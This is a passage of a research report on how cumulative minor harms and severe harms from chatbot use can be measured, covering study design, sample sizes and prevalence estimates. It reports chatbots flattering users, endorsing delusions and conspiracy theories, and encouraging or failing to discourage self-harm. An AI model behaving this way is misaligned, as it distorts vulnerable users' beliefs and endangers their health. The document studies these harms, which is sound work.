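The evidence is too thin to choose between these patterns. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the shift in whose advice people sought appeared early and then persisted, which resembles levelling off, but three weeks is a short time to judge. Fan cites a study by Barcaui of 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Benefits can also last, as most of the gain in Contractor and Reyes's trial remained after a week. The last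 two studies concern how long an effect lasts, so they don't show what another year of use would add.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test than students without it. By a second session, scores had fallen in both groups. Without the comparison group, a researcher might have blamed the AI for ordinary forgetting.

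Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that small harms build up, and that developers miss them because they train chatbots on users' immediate satisfaction. Their most relevant evidence is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded. But the evidence for some of the long-term risks they list comes from short experiments. For example, Cheng and colleagues measured people's distorted sense of responsibility in conflicts after a single conversation or reply. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) is more cautious, describing irreversible decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

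### A model of practice and disuse

Researchers can also write down assumptions about practice and calculate what would follow from them. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, do this with a simulation in which each skill has a value from 0 to 1. After each task that uses the skill,

new skill = old skill + *a* × (1 − old skill) × *r*

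Here *r* is how much of the skill the task requires, and *a* is the learning rate. The simulation sets *a* to 0.05 for someone working alone and 0.00105 for someone using AI. If a person's skill is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, a task done alone adds 0.01 and a task done with AI adds 0.00021, about a fiftieth as much. A separate term lowers the skill of people who rely on AI repeatedly, at a rate between 0.002 and 0.004 depending on the version.

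Di Santi and Florida built a simulation to test a set of measures, including a drift rate, which is the change in unaided ability between two tests divided by the time between them. Simulated people who always used the AI ended up with minimal skill. The equations assume that people learn little with AI and lose skill by relying on it, so this result is not evidence about real users. Di Santi and Florida state that their results are not estimates of how fast humans lose skills.

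This measure could mislead. In one version of the simulation, the drift rate averaged over the end of the run was −0.0004 for people who always used the AI, which is practically zero. Those people had presumably stopped declining because they had little skill left to lose. A real study of people who had already used chatbots for years could find no decline for the same reason, so researchers need to test people before they start using chatbots.

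### Study designs that cover months or years

Four kinds of study can follow the effects of chatbots for longer than a laboratory session.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trial | Randomly assign people to a chatbot, another version of it or none, and test them repeatedly | Whether the chatbot caused a change, and whether the change grew | People drop out or use other chatbots |
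| Cohort | Repeatedly test people who choose their own level of use | How abilities and beliefs change among heavy and light users | Heavy users may differ in other ways |
| Staggered access | Compare offices or schools that get a chatbot on different dates | Whether changes follow the date of access | Early adopters may differ unless the order is random |
| Natural experiment | Compare people or tasks before and after an outside change, such as a new model | What the change did to a large population | Other things may change at the same time |

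Trials give the clearest evidence of cause, but they rarely run for long. Mitchell and colleagues describe several that lasted three to twelve weeks. It would be hard to keep a comparison group away from chatbots for a year. A year-long trial could instead compare two versions of a chatbot, such as one that gives answers and one that gives hints, but it would miss any harm the two versions share.

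Parikh and colleagues sketch a cohort study of depression that researchers could adapt to minor harms. It would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis for 12 months, measure their chatbot use through surveys and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. The main difficulty is that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots. Education raises a similar problem for studies of skill, because college-educated adults use AI more often, so comparing heavy and light users partly compares people with different schooling.

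Chatbot companies' records cannot show whether small effects last and add up, because they include only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these records to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one of the longest studies so far, by Strömberg and colleagues. Their working paper uses staggered access to AI and 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and in the longer run they did worse on entrance exams. The estimates assume that students who adopted AI would otherwise have progressed like those who had not yet adopted it. That assumption fails if students turned to AI because they were falling behind.

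### What natural experiments can miss

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave researchers an obvious date for before-and-after comparisons. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own work with courses where they could not. It notes that the models' abilities, students' adoption of them, and teachers' policies and grading have changed since the release.

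The average effect across a population can grow without growing in any one person. Rismanchian and colleagues modelled the decline in study time and correct answers as growing every quarter after ChatGPT's release, to allow for its gradual adoption. But if each student who starts using a chatbot loses 5 marks once and no more, and the share of students using one rises from 10% in the first year to 60% in the third, the average loss rises from 0.5 to 3 marks. This looks as if the effect is steadily adding up, although no student's loss has grown.

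Studies can also miss a loss because they use the wrong measure. In *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026), assignment scores did not differ significantly between year groups despite large changes in AI use. But students could resubmit each program until it passed every test, so their scores might not have dropped even if they had learned less.

A change of model offers another natural experiment. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Researchers who had been testing users regularly could have checked whether the users' beliefs or habits shifted after that date. But OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users in response to a severe backlash, so those users could again choose their model.

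### Exposure that spreads and changes

Parikh and colleagues borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes from AI in a person's surroundings, as when an algorithm ranks their news or an insurer uses AI to decide their claim. The clerk has personal exposure, and her customers have ambient exposure even if they have never used a chatbot.

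Unexposed comparison groups are hard to find. If a trial gives a chatbot to half the clerks in an office, the others will read its summaries and may pick up its phrasing and mistakes. The two halves become more alike, so the trial underestimates the effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole offices to use the chatbot or go without it, but they can't shield anyone from AI in the news or in public services.

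The chatbot also adapts to each user, so two people in the same group may have quite different conversations, and companies update their models during a study. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users about two months after the original. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results, but GPT-5's pattern of good and bad behaviour had completely reversed. If a year-long trial finds that an effect stops growing in June, the users may have adapted, or the company may have released a less sycophantic model in May. Researchers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they sent the chatbot the same set of test messages every week and started new groups of participants at different times of year.

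### How many people a study needs

The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs to distinguish it from luck. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if an effect of the expected size exists, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. For a comparison of two equal groups, these choices require roughly

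people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| Effect size (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The three-week sycophancy trial had about 340 people per group if its four groups were equal, enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations but not one of 0.05. It found no significant change in several outcomes, but it could have missed very small effects.

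These figures assume that everyone finishes the study and follows the instructions. If 30% drop out, researchers must recruit about 560 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2, and 9,000 to detect one of 0.05. If a quarter of the group without AI uses it anyway, as happened in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.15 and the study needs about 700 people per group. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals also raises the number, because colleagues tend to resemble each other. If each office has 20 clerks and 5% of the variation in scores is between offices, the study needs nearly twice as many people.

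Testing everyone beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves that number.

Running a study for longer can help even more. Suppose unaided writing times vary between clerks with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. After 10 weeks, the loss expected if the effect adds up steadily is only 21 seconds different from the loss expected if it levels off, and telling the two apart would take about 3,200 clerks per group. After 50 weeks the difference is 4 minutes, and 25 clerks per group would be enough. Real differences are unlikely to be so neat, but a researcher who wants to know whether an effect adds up should often pay for more months before paying for more people.

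### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Earlier tools have been in use for decades, so they might show what happens after the first few weeks.

Calculators are the most reassuring case. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986), the older of the two reviews that Margondai and colleagues cite, found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder average students' basic skills. This supports the view that it matters when students start using a tool, and that teachers can protect a skill by continuing to teach it. But a pupil with a calculator must still work out which numbers to multiply, whereas a chatbot can read the whole problem and write out the solution. Calculators are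 also almost never wrong, so their users have less need to check the answers than chatbot users do.

Research on search engines and memory shows the risk of relying on weak evidence. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that hard trivia questions made people think of computers, and that people remembered statements less well when they expected a computer to save them. The first finding came from a task in which people named the colours of words, and it did not replicate when Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the task with a larger sample in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*. The second has held up better, but *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found it only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save their work.

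Those experiments tested whether people store a particular fact, not whether years of searching weaken memory. Failing to store a fact is closer to reduced deliberation than to skill atrophy. Searching also differs from using a chatbot, because a search engine usually leaves the user to read and compare several pages, while a chatbot can supply a finished argument.

Satellite navigation is the closest of the three to atrophy. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as a case where offloading can weaken specific skills. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Retesting the same people is the right way to measure this, but 13 is a very small sample, and the drivers chose how much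 to use GPS. A decline in spatial memory also gives little reason to expect drivers to reason less well about unrelated tasks. A chatbot might affect more abilities because people use it for more kinds of task, or it might affect each ability less because none goes unused for long.

### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists disagree about whether small effects matter in the long run. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that they often do, using an example from baseball. A batter's skill barely predicts whether he will get a hit in a single turn at bat; the correlation is about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But over a season of about 550 turns, a player who succeeds 30% of the time gets 165 hits and one who succeeds 20% of the time gets 110, a difference worth millions of dollars in salary.

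The batting example shows that consequences can add up even when the person doesn't change. The batter's ability stays the same while the total number of hits grows. Funder and Ozer make the same point about a worker whose job leaves her tired and slightly more likely to quarrel with her husband. She recovers every night, but after two years the quarrels may have damaged the marriage. Similarly, the insurance clerk might be able to check a summary on any given morning, and her customers would still receive 12 more wrong payments each year. Belief drift and skill atrophy are different because the claim there is that the person changes a little more each time.

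Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argued that psychology should accept small effects as the norm because they can become meaningful over time and across large populations. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022) that anyone who says an effect accumulates must give evidence, or at least a testable argument. They pointed to research on implicit bias, where psychologists claimed that small effects accumulate but could not show it.

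They also criticise a popular comparison with aspirin, which has a correlation of only 0.03 with preventing heart attacks. That number is small partly because most people in the study would never have had a heart attack. A bulletproof vest would also seem nearly useless in a sample that included millions of people who were never shot at. Psychologists usually study people they expect to be affected, so a small average effect in their experiments may really be small for everyone. A chatbot trial could resemble either case, depending on whether it recruits people who do the task being studied.

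Another objection is that small effects may be noise. In large data sets, nearly everything about people is slightly related to everything else, and Primbs and colleagues cite an estimate that in some fields these background correlations reach 0.10. For two equal groups, that corresponds to a d of about 0.2, the same size as the loss in the repeated fraction experiment. The fraction experiment avoids this problem because it assigned people at random, but background correlations could explain a gap of 0.2 between heavy and light users in a cohort study, however many people the study included.

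In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues object that researchers often name only the forces that would make an effect grow. They found 48 articles that cited Götz and colleagues, 31 of which did so to justify the importance of an effect. None considered why the effect might not be important. An effect can grow through repetition or through a cascade, as when one clerk's unchecked summary misleads three colleagues. But people also get used to things, return to their usual level, or push back. A user may tire of flattery, and the clerk may start checking again after an embarrassing mistake. Funder and Ozer accept that these counteracting forces exist and that psychologists' theories seldom specify when effects will accumulate.

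The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and their dispute affects estimates of minor harm. Anyone who extends the results of a short experiment to a year should state how they expect the effect to change over time and what result would prove them wrong. For example, the clerk should be five times as far behind after 50 weeks as after 10 if her losses add up steadily, but only about one and a half times as far behind if they level off as in the table.

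## Estimating how often harm of each severity occurs

Besides how far the insurance clerk falls behind in a year, we need to know how many people are like her. Researchers look for such numbers mainly in conversation logs, companies' statistics on their users, health records, surveys and case reports.

The man who thinks he has overturned physics would look different in each data source. In the logs, he might appear as sixty separate conversations, with nothing linking them to one person. In a company's weekly statistics, he is one user, counted again each week his messages look manic. He appears in health records only if he sees a doctor who writes down that he uses a chatbot. He appears in a survey only if it reaches him or someone who has noticed his condition. He becomes a case report if a psychiatrist writes about him, or if his wife contacts a support group.

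Probably none of these sources would record the clerk as someone a chatbot had harmed. Her conversations are ordinary requests for summaries, she has no reason to see a doctor, and she may not have noticed any change to report. Researchers therefore have more counts of severe cases than of minor harms, even though minor harms are probably far more common.

### Conversations, weekly users and people per year

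Two of the best-known estimates are both about 0.07%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study of the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them.

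The match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish researchers counted only psychiatric patients whose notes, over almost three years, suggested that a chatbot had made them worse.

Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how long each person stays ill. If the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, 0.07% of users would do so in a year. If they were different people each week, the yearly figure would be 52 times as high, or 3.6%. Between these extremes, and provided that the number of ill users stays steady,

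new episodes per year = share of users in a given week × 52 ÷ length of an episode in weeks

Of the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 84 recorded how long symptoms lasted, and the median was four months, or about 17 weeks. With that duration, the weekly rate of 0.07% becomes 0.07% × 52 ÷ 17 = 0.21% a year, or about 2,100 episodes per million weekly users. In the middle half of those 84 reports, symptoms lasted from 1.5 to 9 months, which would give yearly rates from 0.56% to 0.09%. The calculation assumes that OpenAI detects every ill user in every week of an episode and never flags anyone else.

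Rates per conversation are even harder to convert. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations are worrying and that every user has five conversations a week. If the worrying conversations are spread randomly across users, about 18% of users will have at least one in a year. If they all come from a small group of users, and half of that group's conversations are worrying, only about 0.15% of users will have any. Researchers cannot distinguish these two situations using logs that do not link conversations to people.

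Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, attempted a fuller conversion. They started from another OpenAI figure, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all the main chatbots and multiplied it by their estimate of weekly users in the United States, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Adding up the weeks gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these figures, the number of bad responses rose, but their share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

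The fall is more believable than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations. OpenAI warns that it chose test cases its models were likely to get wrong, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower, and the estimate of millions of bad responses is probably too high.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, conducted the largest study of conversation logs. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk that each remaining conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality,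 value judgements or actions, scoring each of the three separately as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

The model's instructions included examples of each level. The risk to beliefs is mild if a user asks whether 5G masts caused COVID and the chatbot replies that there has been a lot of debate, without giving the scientific consensus. It is moderate if a user hears clicking from a television and the chatbot agrees that a neighbour may be spying through it. It is severe if a user wants to invest their life savings according to the phases of the moon and the chatbot calls the method impressive.

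Sharma and colleagues report that 0.076% of conversations carried a severe risk to beliefs. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the mild and moderate rates.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

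For beliefs, conversations with a mild risk outnumber those with a severe one by about 22 to 1. The scale rates the conversation rather than its effect on the user, so this is not the ratio of minor harms to severe cases. For example, a conversation in which the chatbot praises the moon method is rated severe even if the user laughs at the praise. A user could also ruin a friendship over a mildly flattering answer, and that conversation would still be rated mild.

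To measure harm more directly, Sharma and colleagues had the model look for signs that a distortion had actually happened, which they call "actualised" distortion. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of them. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements, which is unsurprising, since people rarely say that their values have changed.

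The researchers regard these rates as a likely minimum, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot. But mistaken ratings could inflate the rates, and the researchers had only a few real examples to test this part of the method on.

The risks depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried some kind of moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those on society and culture and 5% of those on health. (The figures in Anthropic's summary are somewhat higher, at 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%.) The rate was close to zero for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved identically on each subject.

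Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or which users leave ratings had changed. Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied, so complaints are a poor way to count distorted beliefs.

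### How far to trust the ratings

To check the model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales: the three risks and four circumstances that might worsen them, such as emotional attachment or a personal crisis. The model's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The standard also accepts confusing moderate with severe, which could change the results a great deal. Moderate risks to beliefs are about five times as common as severe ones, so rating a fifth of the moderate conversations as severe would roughly double the severe rate.

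Severe conversations are also so rare that even a small error rate could distort the estimate. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those the larger model rated. If that model wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce about 1,140 severe ratings, and a test on 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate. Some of the severe ratings must be correct, since the automated summaries describe Claude "confirming" that intelligence agencies were following people. But the true rate could easily be half the published one.

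Mild risks are probably more common than the table shows. In a separate test, the small model that did the first screening discarded about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe risk and a larger share of those with a mild risk.

Rating each conversation separately also misses harm that builds up over many conversations. The man with the energy source might have sixty conversations in which Claude is a little too encouraging, none of them worse than mild. The first screening would probably exclude the clerk's requests for summaries. The study therefore gives no estimate of skill atrophy or reduced deliberation, and only an indirect one of belief drift.

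### Illness that would have appeared anyway

Even a perfect count of chatbot users with delusions would not be a count of harm from chatbots. International studies suggest that roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would include about 300,000 new cases a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Researchers want to know the difference:

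harm from chatbots = illness among users − illness the same people would have had without chatbots

Nobody can observe the second quantity directly. Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* is an interview with John Torous, a psychiatrist who, with two colleagues, has distinguished four roles that a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness. As a co-author, it encourages someone towards a risky act as the two develop a story together. It can also be merely the object of a delusion, as when someone already developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

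If the chatbot is only the object, taking it away would probably not prevent the illness, so the difference is zero. If it is a catalyst, the difference is the whole illness. If it is an amplifier, the difference is somewhere in between. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has been well for six years, then stays up night after night in a fake romance with a chatbot and relapses. She already had the diagnosis, but the chatbot may have caused the entire relapse. If a chatbot brings on at 23 an illness that would otherwise have begun at 25, it has caused two extra years of illness rather than a lifetime of it.

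Causes can also combine. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause of the psychosis. It is unclear whether a tally of cases "caused by AI" should include such a patient.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

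In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which would make the first group about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. The estimates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI cautioned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

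Some of these people may have shown no such signs. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose that 100 users in a million truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 600 others. It would flag 690 users in a million, or about 0.07%, and only about one in eight of them would be a real case. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to check how realistic this example is.

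Even if every case were real, the figures would be consistent with ChatGPT harming nobody. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania. Many people with schizophrenia have no visible symptoms in a given week or don't use ChatGPT, so we would expect OpenAI's figure to be lower. American government surveys find that between 1% and 2% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If 1.5% of users did so, and each mentioned it to ChatGPT in five different weeks of that year, the weekly figure would be about 0.14% even if ChatGPT had influenced none of them.

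None of this shows that ChatGPT is harmless. OpenAI's figures measure how many people in trouble talk to it, and so how many a bad response could reach.

### Patients' records

The Danish researchers searched the records of everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of one region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, including 11 with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

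These numbers almost certainly undercount patients with such problems, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls them "the tip of the iceberg". But the notes cannot show how any of the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot, and some may have been getting worse anyway. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period, and Aarhus University suggests this was partly because staff had become more aware of them.

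Torous, by contrast, expected to see many patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but they never came. He thinks a chatbot is very rarely the catalyst for psychosis. The two psychiatrists disagree less than it seems, since Østergaard is mainly concerned about people who already have a severe mental illness.

Evidence of this kind is only beginning to appear. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records at an American medical centre and could point to only one earlier published analysis, the Danish one. Researchers at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, plan to count mentions of chatbots in the trust's records and look at whether they seem connected to psychotic symptoms.

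### Reports, news stories and a survey of psychologists

The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the number of users they came from is unknown, but they show that mentions of earlier illness depend on who is reporting. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only 9% of relatives, partners and friends mentioned one, but their form did not ask about it. The overall figure of about a third therefore probably understates how many people had a diagnosis before they used a chatbot.

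In databases of news stories, one or two entries can account for most of the harm counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. In a second database, after removing duplicates and stories that were not about particular people, they found one suicide in 2024 and four people harmed in 2025. Such counts are minimums because they mostly miss harms that the news doesn't report.

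Surveys of professionals can also mislead. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 15% of psychologists in a survey had patients who developed delusional thinking associated with AI use. That figure is a share of psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist saw 50 patients a year and 15% of psychologists had one such patient each, the rate among patients would be 0.3%.

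### A survey of friends and relatives

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2025), gives one of the few estimates of how often harm occurs per person per year. Alexander asked his readers whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis, and received 4,156 responses. Readers did not know the survey's subject beforehand, so those who knew of a case were no more likely to take part.

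Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, or 623,400 in all. Respondents reported 77 cases among them, about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This is good evidence for the assumed 150 people but weaker evidence for the number of cases, because respondents know their friends' names, but a friend may hide a delusion.

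He then sorted the 60 cases that had a clear enough description and seemed to fit:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and became eccentric but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

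Counting only the last group gives a strict estimate of about 1 in 100,000 people a year. It rests on only six cases, so even allowing only for chance, the true figure could be a third as high or twice as high. It may include people whose friends didn't know about their earlier problems, and some who would have become psychotic anyway. It also leaves out everyone like the woman with bipolar disorder, whose relapse would be real harm. So the strict estimate doesn't measure the harm chatbots cause. Neither does the loose one, which includes people who were already psychotic and whom chatbots may not have made worse.

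Alexander's readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he could not say which way this would bias the result. He presents it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The strict estimate helps explain why psychiatrists might not notice an increase. The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants. At a rate of 25 per 100,000, about 350 of them would develop a psychotic disorder in an average year, and chance could move that number up or down by more than 30. An extra 1 in 100,000 would add 14 cases, too few to stand out in one year's statistics.

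### The best available rates

The table uses the levels of the harm severity distribution. "Empty" means none of these sources provides a usable rate. The units differ, so the rows cannot be added or divided without the kind of conversion described above. The looser figure for delusions happens to equal the 100 severe cases per million in the invented distribution at the start, but that distribution also included self-harm and death.

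| Severity and type of harm | Best available rate | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: skill atrophy | Empty | – | Trials give average losses, not the number of people affected |
| Minor: reduced deliberation | Empty | – | Laboratory rates come from puzzles on which researchers made the chatbot wrong |
| Minor: belief drift | 1 in 60 with a mild risk to beliefs (Anthropic) | Conversations | Rates the conversation, not any change in the user |
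| Minor or moderate: acting on a distorted belief, or regretting an action | 0.048% for beliefs, 0.018% for actions (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations | Depends on what users tell the chatbot |
| Moderate: unhealthy attachment | 0.15% with possible signs (OpenAI) | Users active in a week | Unknown share of false alarms, and attachment may not be harmful |
| Severe: delusions, including in people already ill | 1 in 10,000 (Alexander) | People per year | Does not separate harm from illness that would have appeared anyway |
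| Severe: psychosis with no known risk factor | 1 in 100,000 (Alexander) | People per year | Rests on six second-hand descriptions |
| Severe: self-harm due to a chatbot | Empty | – | OpenAI's 0.15% counts signs of suicidal planning, whatever their cause |
| Severe: death due to a chatbot | Empty | – | Individual reports set a minimum but have no denominator |

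## Testing whether minor and severe harms have the same cause

Counts of minor harms and severe cases do not show whether the two are connected. The same effect could cause both, as with salt, which raises blood pressure a little in many people who eat a lot of it and leads to strokes in some who were already at high risk. Or severe cases could occur without widespread minor harm, as with peanuts, which kill a few allergic people and do most other people no harm.

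Chatbots might harm most users slightly and a few severely, as salt does, or harm only a susceptible few, as peanuts do. In the first case, a man who thinks he has overturned physics is an extreme example of a shift that affects most users. Each severe case would then be evidence that many other people have become slightly too sure of something, and making chatbots less flattering would help all of them. In the second case, severe cases would not be evidence about other users, and it would make more sense to find and protect the few who react badly.

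Only some minor harms may share a cause with severe ones. The insurance clerk became slower because she stopped writing summaries, and lack of writing practice is unlikely to cause delusions. Belief drift is more likely to share a cause with severe harms, because sycophancy could make ordinary users slightly overconfident and also contribute to delusions.

### What a small shift does to the extremes

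Geoffrey Rose thought that mental illness largely follows the salt pattern. In *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* (1993), he argued that doctors should ask how much of a disorder a person has, instead of whether the person has it. Across regions of the United Kingdom, the average score on a mental health questionnaire predicted how many people scored high enough to count as cases, with a correlation of 0.92. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) reported similar correlations, between 0.78 and 0.97, for blood pressure, body mass index, alcohol and salt across 52 populations. Part of each correlation is automatic, because people with extreme values, such as heavy drinkers, also raise the average.

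Suppose people's certainty about some false belief follows a bell curve, and chatbots raise everyone's certainty by 0.2 standard deviations. Someone who used to be 1.8 standard deviations above the old average is now 2 above it, so the share of people more than 2 above it is now the share that used to be more than 1.8 above it.

| Distance above the old average | Share before | Share after | Increase | Extra people per million |
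|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.28% | 3.59% | 58% | 13,200 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 0.256% | 89% | 1,200 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 0.0072% | 128% | 41 |

A shift that psychologists call small thus nearly doubles the number of people beyond 3 standard deviations. But this result depends on four assumptions and can change greatly if any of them is wrong.

- **Everyone moves by the same amount.** If 5% of people move by 4 standard deviations and the rest don't move, the average still rises by 0.2, but the share beyond 3 becomes 4.3%. If the people closest to the threshold never use chatbots, the number of severe cases may not change at all.
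- **The spread stays the same.** If the spread grows by 10% and the average doesn't change, the share beyond 3 rises to 0.32%. If the average rises by 0.2 but the spread shrinks by 10%, the share falls to 0.09%.
- **The bell curve holds at the extremes.** A survey of 1,000 people can check the middle of the curve, but not the part that contains one person in 10,000.
- **A severe case is more of the same thing.** Delusions may involve something that mild overconfidence lacks, such as the effects of several nights without sleep. A person could then be extremely overconfident without being deluded.

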